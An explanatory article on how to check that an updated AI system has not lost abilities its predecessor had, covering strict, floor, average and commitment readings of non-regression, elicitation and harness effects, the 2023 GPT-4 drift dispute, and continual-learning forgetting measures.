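# Checking that an updated AI system can still do what its predecessor could when the tasks cannot be listed

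## What does it mean for an updated AI system not to regress?

Developers often replace an AI system (the *predecessor*) with an updated version (the *successor*), for example by retraining a language model or rewriting the prompts and tools around it. Anyone who relied on the predecessor has reason to care whether the successor can still do what the predecessor could. Software engineers call the loss of something that used to work a *regression*, and *non-regression* is the claim that an update has caused no such loss.

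Checking that an updated system has not regressed requires tasks. A *task* is an input or a situation together with a rule for deciding whether the system succeeded. A *grader* is whatever applies that rule, such as a program comparing two numbers, a person reading an essay, or sometimes another model. If the tasks form a fixed list, the check is simple in principle, because one can run both versions on the list and compare the results. But users bring a general-purpose assistant whatever they need, and nobody, including the developer, can list everything its predecessor could do.

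Regression is a practical problem for people who build on models they do not control. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, describe how providers of language models update them silently and retire old versions on a schedule. OpenAI had changed the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo twice by November 2023, so an application could start to behave differently even though its developer had changed nothing. Systems that modify themselves face the same problem at every modification, because they need a rule (an *acceptance gate*) for deciding from test results whether the new version replaces the current one.

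### Regression testing in software

The established practice in software engineering is to keep a set of tests and rerun them after each change to the program. *Lessons learned from replicating a study on information-retrieval based test case prioritization* (2022) quotes the field's standard vocabulary, which defines regression testing as testing to find out whether a change has harmed functionality, reliability or performance, or introduced new defects.

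Das and Gary (2025), in *Formalizing Regression Testing for Agile and Continuous Integration Environments*, define regression testing mathematically, building on 1997 work by Rothermel and Harrold. A stored test has an identifier, an input, and the output that the specification prescribes for that input. Each version of a program has its own specifications and tests, and regression testing concerns only the specifications that both versions share. Under the *retest-all* rule, engineers run every shared test on both versions. The result is 1 if all outcomes agree and 0 if any differ. A 0 does not by itself block a release, since teams also weigh how severe the defects are. Most teams run only some of the stored tests. Large companies produce hundreds of builds a day, and the time available for testing limits how many tests they can run.

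The hard part of a stored test is the prescribed output. Engineers call the source of right answers an *oracle*. The review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) uses leap years to illustrate the difficulty. The right answers are known for a function that recognises leap years, but for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers therefore use substitutes, such as checking a condition that any right answer meets (a year reported as a leap year must be divisible by 4), or running two programs that should agree and investigating every disagreement.

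An especially easy way to judge a new version is the *regression oracle*, which treats whatever the previous version did as right. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, give an example of how this can go wrong. A new product in a database should start with an empty list of suppliers, but a careless test accepts either an empty list or a missing value. If the old version already returns the missing value, the test passes, and it will keep passing for every later version with the same bug. Tests written by language models have a similar weakness. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites evidence that these tests tend to record what the code does instead of what its author intended.

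The regression oracle has a further defect when applied to AI systems. Two good answers to the same request rarely match word for word, so comparing outputs would report a change almost every time. It is more sensible to have the grader judge each version separately and then compare the verdicts, but the result then depends on the grader. If a lenient grader credits the predecessor with tasks it never solved, a strict test of the successor will report losses that never happened.

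### Four readings of the claim

Let F be the family of tasks that matter. Let p(x) be 1 if the predecessor solved task x and 0 if it did not, and define s(x) the same way for the successor. The claim that "nothing was lost" could mean any of four things.

| Reading | What must hold | What people have to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | For every x in F: if p(x) = 1, then s(x) = 1 | The family F |
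| Floor | In every category C, the successor solves at least the share f(C) of the tasks | The categories and their floors |
| Average | Mean of s under D ≥ mean of p under D, minus m | The distribution D and the margin m |
| Commitment | The successor meets every written commitment still in force | The text of the commitments |

A distribution D describes how often each task comes up, and the margin m is the largest drop in average performance that people agree to tolerate. The strict reading rules out only losses, so a successor can solve additional tasks and still satisfy it. But retest-all reports any difference, including gains. This is rarely a problem for software teams, because nearly all their stored tests already passed on the old version, leaving few gains to report.

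The strict claim is equivalent to the average claim with a margin of zero, asserted for every possible distribution of tasks. If the successor solves everything the predecessor solved, its average cannot be lower under any distribution. Conversely, if its average is at least as high under every distribution, that includes the distribution that puts all its weight on a single task x, so x is not lost. Testing on one chosen distribution checks the average claim only for that distribution.

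An invented example shows how far the readings can differ. A developer has 1,000 tasks, of which the predecessor solves 700 and the successor solves 760. Each task is *kept* (both versions solve it), *lost* (only the predecessor does), *gained* (only the successor does) or *never solved*. A lost task is also called a *negative flip*.

| Category | Tasks | Kept | Lost | Gained | Never solved | Solved before | Solved after |
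|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 400 | 250 | 10 | 80 | 60 | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Translation | 300 | 212 | 8 | 22 | 58 | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Summaries | 200 | 146 | 4 | 14 | 36 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 100 | 32 | 38 | 4 | 26 | 70.0% | 36.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 640 | 60 | 120 | 180 | 70.0% | 76.0% |

On the strict reading, one lost task is enough to count as a regression, and the successor lost 60 of the 700 tasks that the predecessor solved (8.6%). A developer who kept only the overall scores could not have known this, because totals of 700 and 760 are compatible with anything from no losses to 240 losses and 300 gains.

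If the successor must score at least 60% in every category, it also fails, because it scores below that on spreadsheet formulas. But if the developer groups code and spreadsheets into a single "technical work" category, the score for that category rises from 66.0% for the predecessor to 73.2% for the successor, and the successor passes. The same two systems can therefore get different verdicts depending on how the developer groups the tasks.

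The average over the 1,000 tasks rises by 6 points, so the successor passes whatever margin is allowed for a drop. But for a firm with 40% of its requests in spreadsheets and 20% in each other category, the average falls from 70.7% to 62.5%. Suppose also that the developer's documentation promised only correct answers to simple sums. If the successor still gets those right, it meets every written commitment, even though users have lost more than half of the spreadsheet tasks that used to work. A developer can also withdraw a promise, which removes it from the specifications that the two versions share, so regression tests no longer cover it.

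Real updates behave in much the same way. Ma and colleagues compared five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 on labelling comments as toxic or not. One update, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, raised average accuracy by 11.8 points on a set of general internet comments but lowered it by 16.8 points on discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Whether the update counted as a regression on this task therefore depended on the distribution of comments tested. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved after an update, at least one formerly correct label still turned wrong. On the GitHub set, 90% of the losses fell on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data.

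Their conclusion favours the floor reading, or something near it. With 10.9% of individual predictions going from right to wrong, they regard a separate test for each item as unworkable and the overall score as too coarse, so they propose thresholds for slices of the data. This is a reasonable answer to what a team can monitor, but it leaves open who defines the slices. Ma and colleagues could find the clusters in the GitHub discussions because the dataset's creators had already labelled the discussions by topic, target and severity.

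### Infinite task families and open-ended ones

All the readings except the commitment reading assume that someone can say which tasks belong to the family. This can be possible even when the family is infinite. For example, no one can list every sum of two numbers of equal length, but a short rule generates them all by choosing a length n and then two n-digit numbers. A tester can draw sums at random for every n up to 50, grade the answers with an ordinary calculator, report exactly which lengths the test covered, and state the strict claim without ambiguity.

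An *open-ended task family* has no complete list of tasks, no rule for generating them and no agreed distribution to sample from. "Whatever an office worker might ask an assistant to do" is one example. Next month's requests may include a kind of work that has no category yet, and two honest testers who each try to draw a representative sample will draw different ones.

A tester may write a generator anyway, such as a program that fills templates with names and figures. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) warns about this with an example from compiler testing. The set of programs that never stop running has an exact definition, yet no generator can produce all of them. A tester who generates only some of them tests a weaker property than the one intended, and the paper recommends making that substitution explicitly. Similarly, results from templates support a claim about tasks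 of that form, not about office work as a whole.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses "open-ended" in another technical sense. It considers a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs or game strategies, while an observer tries to predict them. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable. Novelty means that, if the observer stops learning at any given time, there is always a less predictable artifact further on. Learnability means that a longer history makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A television showing static is not open-ended, because it stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise.

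This definition concerns what a system produces, whereas an open-ended task family concerns what people may ask of it, and either can occur without the other. AdA is an agent that learns to play games in a simulated 3D world called XLand2. Successive snapshots show abilities that a human observer had not seen before, and Hughes and colleagues count AdA as open-ended over about a month of training, after which the novelty levels off. Its tasks, however, come from a generator with 25 billion variants, a huge but closed family that a tester could sample from to compare two snapshots. Conversely, Hughes and colleagues argue that the large general-purpose models of 2024 were not open-ended in their sense, yet people were already bringing those models tasks that no one could enumerate.

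### Why a finite test leaves the strict claim undecided

Suppose a tester has a finite set T of stored tasks, and the predecessor also solved at least one task y outside T. Successor A behaves exactly like the predecessor on every task, and successor B does the same except that it fails y. Both give identical results on T, but the strict claim is true of A and false of B, so no rule based only on results on T can be right about both. The same problem can recur after the tester adds y to T, because in an infinite family the predecessor may have solved another task outside the enlarged set.

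Dijkstra (1970) famously remarked in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception: if a function has finitely many inputs, a tester can try them all. This exception is of little use for language models, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10^500 different inputs that are 100 pieces long.

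If a system's answers vary between runs, even testing it on every input would not be enough to settle whether it has regressed. Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, distinguish obligations, which require a system to exhibit some behaviour, from prohibitions, which forbid one. A tester who can only observe outputs sees a sample of what the system does, which can show that a behaviour occurs but not that it never occurs. "The successor can solve x" is an obligation, so one success confirms it, but no number of failures rules out a success on the next run or with a better prompt. A failure proves a loss only if the tester assumes that the system always answers the same way, or defines capability as *reliable* success under stated conditions. The usual summary, that one counterexample refutes the strict claim, depends on such an assumption.

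Inspecting the successor instead of running it does not solve the problem in general. Rice's theorem, on which *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* relies, implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program in a general-purpose programming language, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Whether two programs behave identically is a question of this sort, and *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) notes that it is undecidable when the programs may run forever. These results do not rule out a proof about one particular pair of programs, and such a proof is easy for two short addition routines. But for two versions of a large model doing office work, nobody has the formal statement of the task that a proof would need.

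Random testing gives evidence about how often two programs differ. If they differ on a share δ of inputs, they agree on all of m randomly drawn tests with probability (1 − δ)^m, which shrinks quickly as m grows. Running many tests is therefore likely to reveal a large difference, but it requires a distribution to draw from and can never show that δ is zero.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, reports that the tests already in one coding agent's code repository caught 25.3% of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour. A suite that researchers had optimised for sensitivity caught 59.9%. A changed behaviour need not be a lost capability, so these figures do not measure regressions directly, but they show how many changes a reasonable set of tests can miss.

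This gap arises repeatedly in self-modifying systems. Some designs accept an update only if the successor still solves the tasks solved earlier, and others limit how much performance can drop on a set of tested skills. Pu and colleagues point out that both rules protect only the tested skills. Updates do sometimes damage other skills. In experiments they review, where the stream of tasks changed over time, an agent's edits to its shared prompts or workspace interfered with earlier tasks and with tasks it had not yet seen.

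## What counts as something the earlier version could do?

The strict reading of non-regression needs a list of tasks that the predecessor could solve. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Whether it "could do" the task depends on how many attempts it gets and how often it must succeed. It also depends on the prompt, the tools, the limit on *tokens* (the word pieces a model reads and writes) and the *harness* (the software around the model that supplies all of these). *Elicitation* means choosing conditions that bring out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists prompts and external tools among its methods and explains that careful elicitation keeps evaluators from underestimating a model.

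Suppose the predecessor solves a task with probability 0.30 per attempt and the successor with probability 0.25. If attempts are independent, a model with success rate q solves the task at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Attempts allowed | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 51% | 44% |
| 4 | 76% | 68% |
| 8 | 94% | 90% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 99.0% |

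If "can do" means succeeding at least half the time, neither version can do the task with one attempt, so there is no regression. With two attempts, the predecessor can do it and the successor can't, so the update caused a regression. With three or more attempts, both can do it, so there is again no regression. If the threshold is 90%, the regression appears only at seven or eight attempts (at eight, the successor succeeds 89.99% of the time). The two systems are the same in every case, and only the definition changes. A tester could avoid thresholds by reporting both success rates, but estimating them takes many runs because results vary between runs of the same model.

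Allowing eight attempts also assumes that someone can recognise the good one. A programmer with automated tests often can, but a patient asking about a rash usually can't. Using 21 models and 16 benchmarks, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Capability Frontier* that single-run scores understate what models can do. Their estimate assumes an oracle that always picks the best answer across models and runs, so it is an upper limit on what a user could get.

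The relevant limit depends on the purpose. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes average performance from the best an agent can achieve with ample resources, and recommends measuring the latter for early warning of new capabilities. Someone who relies on a model for daily work has more reason to care about average performance.

### Definitions of capability

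Philosophers have often analysed a person's abilities as the things she would do if she tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to language models. They identify the model with its architecture and trained parameters, and treat everything else, including prompts, sampling methods and content filters, as background conditions. On their definition, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across instances of X when it "tries" to do X. They say a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X, and they do not claim that models have intentions.

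The definition requires reliability to exclude luck, since a program that prints random tokens will occasionally print a right answer. The phrase "some set of background conditions" means that a model can still have a capability even if it fails when prompted badly. The clause about trying excludes coincidences. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right sum without adding the numbers.

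Harding and Sharadin also propose a test of whether a model is trying to do a task. The tester changes a number in the question, which should change the answer, and then rewords the question, which should not. The tester discards outputs that fail these checks, calculates the success rate on the rest, and repeats the procedure under several sets of background conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses their definition of capability.

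The definition is hard to use for non-regression, because no number of failed prompts shows that the successor lacks a capability. Harding and Sharadin also discuss a case in which fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) works so well that no prompt can get the model to attempt hate speech. "If it tried, it would succeed" may still be true of the model, yet it seems natural to say that the capability has gone. They suggest a possible repair, which is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. Non-regression needs something like this, because otherwise a successor that refused to draft a legal letter, whatever the prompt, could count as having lost no capability.

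Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) give a more practical engineering definition in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, where a capability is a detailed specification of expected behaviour, such as a pedestrian detector recognising people in wheelchairs. In ordinary software, one violation of a specification is a bug. Because machine-learning models make occasional mistakes, Yang and colleagues instead measure a failure rate and treat the specification as a soft lower bound. In one of their scenarios, a data scientist keeps test suites for such capabilities as regression tests.

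This is close to the floor reading of non-regression. It is much easier to check than Harding and Sharadin's definition, but it covers only what somebody thought to specify. The result also depends on how engineers turn a specification into test items. Yang and colleagues built two suites for handling negation in product reviews. One used reviews containing "not" or "n't", which made up 51.6% of their validation data. The other used reviews containing other negative words, such as "never" and "nobody", which made up 18.7%. A model could do well on one suite and badly on the other. There is some evidence that scores on such suites help predict performance beyond the test items. Across 100 sentiment classifiers with similar accuracy on the original type of review, scores on eight capability suites improved predictions of accuracy for five of ten other product categories. But judging whether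 a review is positive is a much narrower task than general office work.

Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, define capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. The items in each group, which they call a *capability slice*, share the kind of information supplied, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of the answer. Li and colleagues look for repeated failures across a slice before inferring a weakness, because a single failure may be due to ambiguous wording or an unlucky run.

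This is a sensible way to diagnose a model, but it changes what counts as a regression. A successor that consistently fails one unusual task its predecessor could do has regressed under the strict reading, but its pattern on the slice could stay much the same, so the slice definition might not count the loss. The other tasks in the slice are little help to a user who needed the lost one.

Other theories treat capability as a hidden property that explains test results. In the version that *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes, success depends on how the system's capability level compares with the task's demands. *Position* (2025) discusses a model borrowed from educational testing, in which capability is a list of separate skills. For example, the sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. A system with both skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is its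 rate of slips, and a system lacking either skill answers correctly with probability g, its rate of lucky guesses. An update could therefore lower a score by raising s without removing any skill. It could also raise a score by changing the guesses, which was important in a dispute about GPT-4.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by giving both versions of each model the same prompts for eight tasks, with randomness set low. One task was to decide whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4 appeared to have become far worse at this task.

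In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the study had found a change in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They argued that all four models were guessing, and that testing only primes had made a change in the usual guess look like a lost skill. They also expected behaviour to change without a loss of capability, because models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, whereas the fine-tuning that developers do regularly mostly affects how a model responds to a given prompt.

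The revised study uses 500 primes and 500 composites, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Chen and colleagues report the following accuracies.

| Version | Asked for the answer only | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% |

These results seem to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's, because a model that almost always answered "prime" could not score 84% on this set. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. A model that answers "composite" for even numbers and multiples of 5, and "prime" for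 everything else, would do well on their set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

The March version of GPT-4 probably had the limited skill of recognising composites with small factors when it wrote out its steps. The June version did not show that skill under the same prompt. It had mostly stopped writing out steps even when asked to, and its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. By Harding and Sharadin's test, many of its answers would not count as attempts, because replacing a prime with a composite hardly ever changed the answer.

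Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a test containing only primes cannot distinguish a lost skill from a changed guess. But their objection does not show that the June version kept all its predecessor's abilities. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues report a prompt that brought the June version back to 84%. The argument about pre-training makes it plausible that such a prompt existed, but not certain, since further training can also damage what a model has learned. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

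The study's programming results raise a similar issue. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as successful only if the whole response ran as a program. The June version of GPT-4 tended to add other text around its code, which made the response fail. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. Their complaint is fair if a person copies the code out by hand, but if a company's software runs each response automatically, the extra text stops the product from working.

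Narayanan and Kapoor concede that changed behaviour and lost capability can affect users in very similar ways. People spend a lot of time finding prompts that work, and an update can make those prompts useless. The distinction therefore matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether users have lost something. Rewriting the prompts may be enough if the new model still has the capability; otherwise, users need the old model or further training of the new one.

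To test for what Harding and Sharadin call a *deployment-specific* ability, the tester fixes the conditions that users cannot change and varies only those they can. A developer building on a model can rewrite prompts and add code to extract a program from a longer answer. A customer whose bank offers a menu of six questions can do neither. An update could therefore remove an ability for the customer but not for the developer. A claim that nothing has regressed should state whether it concerns the best conditions anyone can find or the conditions users already have.

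### Loss of access and loss of knowledge

A *loss of access* means the successor can still do the task, but the old way of asking no longer works. A *loss of knowledge* means the update has damaged whatever the model used to solve the task. Researchers call an apparent loss *spurious forgetting* when the skill comes back with a different prompt or a little retraining.

A model can lose access to an ability when it starts to interpret a prompt as setting a different task. Harding and Sharadin suggest that giving a few worked examples in the prompt helps the model settle on the intended task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success once it is attempting that task. On their account, fine-tuning on human preferences makes a model attempt harmful tasks much less often but leaves it about as likely to succeed when it does. They point to evidence that a little further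 fine-tuning easily undoes this training and that adversarial prompts get around it, neither of which one would expect if the training had erased the skill.

Li and colleagues continued training a language model and found that most benchmark scores improved, but that its score on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, fell by 46.82%, from about 47 to 25.14. The model often still gave the right answer but then kept writing, which made the grader reject the output. Because of an error, the training had stopped teaching the model to produce the token that marks the end of an answer. When Li and colleagues restored that signal, without changing the training data, the score rose to 66.44.

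The failing model was already producing correct answers, which is better evidence that the skill had survived than the final score. The score alone does not prove this, because a model that ends up well above its old score may have learned something new. A grader that looked for the right answer anywhere in the text would have reported a much smaller loss, or none. But for software that accepts only a short answer, the loss was real until Li and colleagues fixed it.

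A skill can also survive while an earlier step fails. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, split ten kinds of visual problem into 46 smaller tasks and tested 12 models that handle images and text. They compared how well the models did on a step unaided and when given correct answers to the steps before it. With those answers, average success on cognitive tasks rose from 0.41 to 0.72, so many apparent failures of reasoning were failures to see what was in the picture. On spatial and temporal tasks, between 72% and 75% of the errors remained with this help, which suggests that the models had more trouble with those tasks themselves.

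The same comparison would help with an update. If the successor fails to plan a route from a map, a tester could give it a correct description of the map. If it then succeeds, the update probably damaged map reading rather than planning. The developer then knows what to repair, but a user who has only the map still can't get a route from the system.

If a new prompt recovers a skill, the updated model still had the skill, but the old prompt no longer elicited it. Recovery through retraining is harder to interpret, because with enough examples a model can learn a skill it never had. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the amount of computation needed. A tester could also retrain a similar model that never had the skill, for comparison. If the updated model recovers the skill after 50 examples and the comparison model needs 5,000 to learn it, the update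 probably left much of the skill in place.

### How much elicitation changes scores

AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models on the same tasks with increasing token limits. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Models solved around 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. They needed at least 30 million to complete one simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

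AISI also estimated each model's *80% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. In earlier work, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so there was no obvious budget at which to stop and treat the result as the model's capability.

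More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on the number of steps rather than from the model.

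The evidence is mixed on how much the harness affects success. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects some very large effects. On a small set of software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in one harness and 34% in another, and GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports almost no effect. Across three models, three harnesses and 642 programming tasks, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Across many benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times that between the best and worst harnesses.

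The choice of harnesses probably explains part of the disagreement. The largest gaps come from comparing a harness built for software engineering with a general-purpose one, while all three harnesses in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* let the model run commands on a codebase. This suggests that a badly suited harness can ruin a model's score and that well-suited harnesses give similar averages.

Similar averages are not enough to show non-regression, however, because a model can solve the same number of tasks with two harnesses without solving the same ones. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds this pattern and estimates an 84% probability that results on individual tasks vary more between harnesses than between models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares changes of harness with reruns and finds that some pairings of model and harness make a difference, but whether a harness helps or hurts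 depends on the model. A harness that suits the predecessor may therefore hold the successor back. If a developer updates the model and the harness together, either change may have caused the negative flips.

Differences in elicitation can affect results more than the differences between versions that a regression test is meant to detect. *Frontier Lag* (2026) attributes this finding to 2024 work on certain agent tasks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A regression test that does not fix the elicitation conditions may mainly measure the tester's choice of prompt and budget.

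### Why the baseline can change later

Let E be the set of conditions a tester has tried, such as four prompts in two harnesses with a stated token limit. Let P(E) be the tasks that the predecessor solves reliably under at least one condition in E, and define S(E) the same way for the successor. The strict claim is that every task in P(E) is also in S(E). Adding conditions to E can only add tasks to the two sets, but it can change the claim from true to false or from false to true.

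The result of the check can change as people find new prompts, even if neither model changes. Suppose that with one prompt the predecessor solves tasks a and b, and the successor solves a, b and c. The successor passes. Then someone finds a prompt with which the predecessor also solves d and the successor doesn't, so the successor fails. A third prompt lets the successor solve d, and it passes again.

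A developer can make a non-regression test easier to pass by eliciting the predecessor's abilities poorly, whether on purpose or through lack of effort. One recent model in AISI's tests had a time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. If the developer had recorded only the 40-minute result, a successor that managed one-hour tasks with 50 million tokens would look like an improvement, even though it would be a severe regression from what its predecessor could do with the same number of tokens.

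Testing both versions under identical conditions removes this advantage but can introduce another. Developers and users may have spent months adjusting their prompts to the predecessor. Reusing those prompts fairly tests whether existing workflows survive the update, but it can underestimate what the successor can do. Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best, provided that the model is really attempting the task. For an update, the tester should also put similar effort into finding those conditions for both versions, or the better-studied model will have an advantage. If the claim is about a whole product, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* allows the harness to count as part of the system, so the tester can compare the old model in its old harness with the new model in its new one.

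Better elicitation can also raise the baseline long after the developer has approved an update. Suppose a developer records that the predecessor cannot reconcile two sets of accounts, so it leaves that task out of the regression test and then releases the successor. Six months later, a user shows that the predecessor does the task reliably if the prompt asks it to sort both sets by date first. The successor fails with every prompt anyone has tried, including that one. The update removed an ability that the developer had recorded as absent. If the developer had instead recorded "failed in ten attempts with these two prompts", it would at least have known that the predecessor might be able to do the task.

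## How do continual-learning benchmarks measure forgetting?

Researchers can avoid some disputes about the baseline by choosing the tasks and testing conditions before training starts. They do this in *continual learning*, the study of systems that learn one task after another. When later training lowers a system's performance on earlier tasks, they call the loss *forgetting*, or *catastrophic forgetting* if it is severe.

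### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced measures that many later benchmarks use or adapt. They train a model on T tasks in sequence, each with its own test set. After each task, they test the model on all T tasks, including those it has not learned yet, and record the results in a matrix R, where R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after the model finishes learning task i. Other studies fill in only the entries for tasks learned so far, as in this invented example.

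| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning task 1 | 90% | | |
| After learning task 2 | 80% | 85% | |
| After learning task 3 | 70% | 82% | 88% |

*Average accuracy* is the mean of the last row:

ACC = (1/T) × Σ R(T,i), for i from 1 to T

Here it is (70 + 82 + 88)/3 = 80%. *Backward transfer* compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the model learned it:

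BWT = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [R(T,i) − R(i,i)], for i from 1 to T − 1

In the example, this is [(70 − 90) + (82 − 85)]/2 = −11.5 points. The sum leaves out the last task because no training follows it. A positive value would mean that later training had improved performance on earlier tasks.

Backward transfer measures the change since the model learned each task, so it does not measure the effect of a single update. If the predecessor is the model after task 2 and the successor is the model after task 3, the average change on the two older tasks is [(70 − 80) + (82 − 85)]/2 = −6.5 points. The other 5 points of loss in backward transfer come from the previous update, which lowered the task 1 score by 10 points.

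Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compare the current score with the best earlier score instead. For task j, after the model has learned k tasks, their forgetting measure is

f(j) = max R(l,j) − R(k,j), with the maximum over all earlier tests of task j

They average this over the earlier tasks. In the three-task example, forgetting is 11.5 points, the same size as backward transfer, because no score rose after the model first learned the task. The two measures differ in an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, where accuracy on the first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and finally to 0.5. The loss is 0.2 by backward transfer and 0.3 by their measure.

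Their measure is closer to what matters to someone who relied on the best version, but it tends to overstate forgetting because the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose a model never changes and answers each of 100 test questions correctly with probability one half. The best of three test scores will average about 54%, while a fourth score will average 50%. The measure would therefore show about 4 points of forgetting on average, whereas backward transfer would average zero.

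Both effects may be present in a matrix from *LifeMem* (2026) for GPT-4o-mini with the Synapse memory method, tested on nine sets of agent tasks. On the ScienceWorld set, the agent scored 35.25% at first, 38.13% after two more sets, and 35.25% again at the end. Backward transfer for ScienceWorld is therefore zero, but the measure based on the best earlier score gives a loss of at least 2.9 points, some or all of which could be noise. *LifeMem* also divides each change by the starting score, which turns the average change across the eight earlier sets from −3.1 points into −7.0%. Backward transfer figures from different studies are therefore not always in the same units.

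Reported values vary widely. *MLLM-CTBench* (2025), which trains image-and-text models on a sequence of tasks, found backward transfer of −15.37 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and −6.43 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A method that discourages changes to parameters important for earlier tasks reduced the Qwen model's drop to 2.50. The models' written reasoning deteriorated less than their final answers, so testing only final answers may overstate how much underlying skill they lost.

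### Why forgetting depends on what the model learned

A system can have a low forgetting score and still perform its tasks poorly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained models on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. When they used a separate small model for each rotation, backward transfer was zero because training one model could not affect another, but average accuracy was only 56%. Their method, GEM, reached 86% with backward transfer of +5 points.

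GEM stores some examples from each earlier task and adjusts any training step that would increase the model's error on them. This is somewhat like running a regression test at every training step, but it directly protects only what the stored examples represent. On a sequence of image-recognition tasks, increasing the number of stored examples from 200 to 5,120 raised GEM's average accuracy from 48.7% to 65.4%.

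The same digit experiment shows how a better starting score can make forgetting look worse. A single ordinary model had backward transfer of −8 points when it trained on each example once and −40 points when it trained on each example five times. Final average accuracy fell by much less, from 53% to 43%. One can recover the average score just after learning from the formula

average of R(i,i) = ACC − ((T − 1)/T) × BWT

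This gives about 61% with one pass through the data and 81% with five. About two-thirds of the increase in measured forgetting therefore came from the model learning more initially, and a third from a worse final result. A model that learns little has little to forget, so anyone comparing two systems by their backward transfer also needs to know their final accuracy.

### What the matrix requires

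The matrix requires a list of tasks, a known moment at which the model learned each one, a baseline score from that moment, and tests that stay the same afterwards. Researchers can supply all of this because they design the training sequence. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes benchmarks for continual fine-tuning as typically a collection of tests on particular end tasks.

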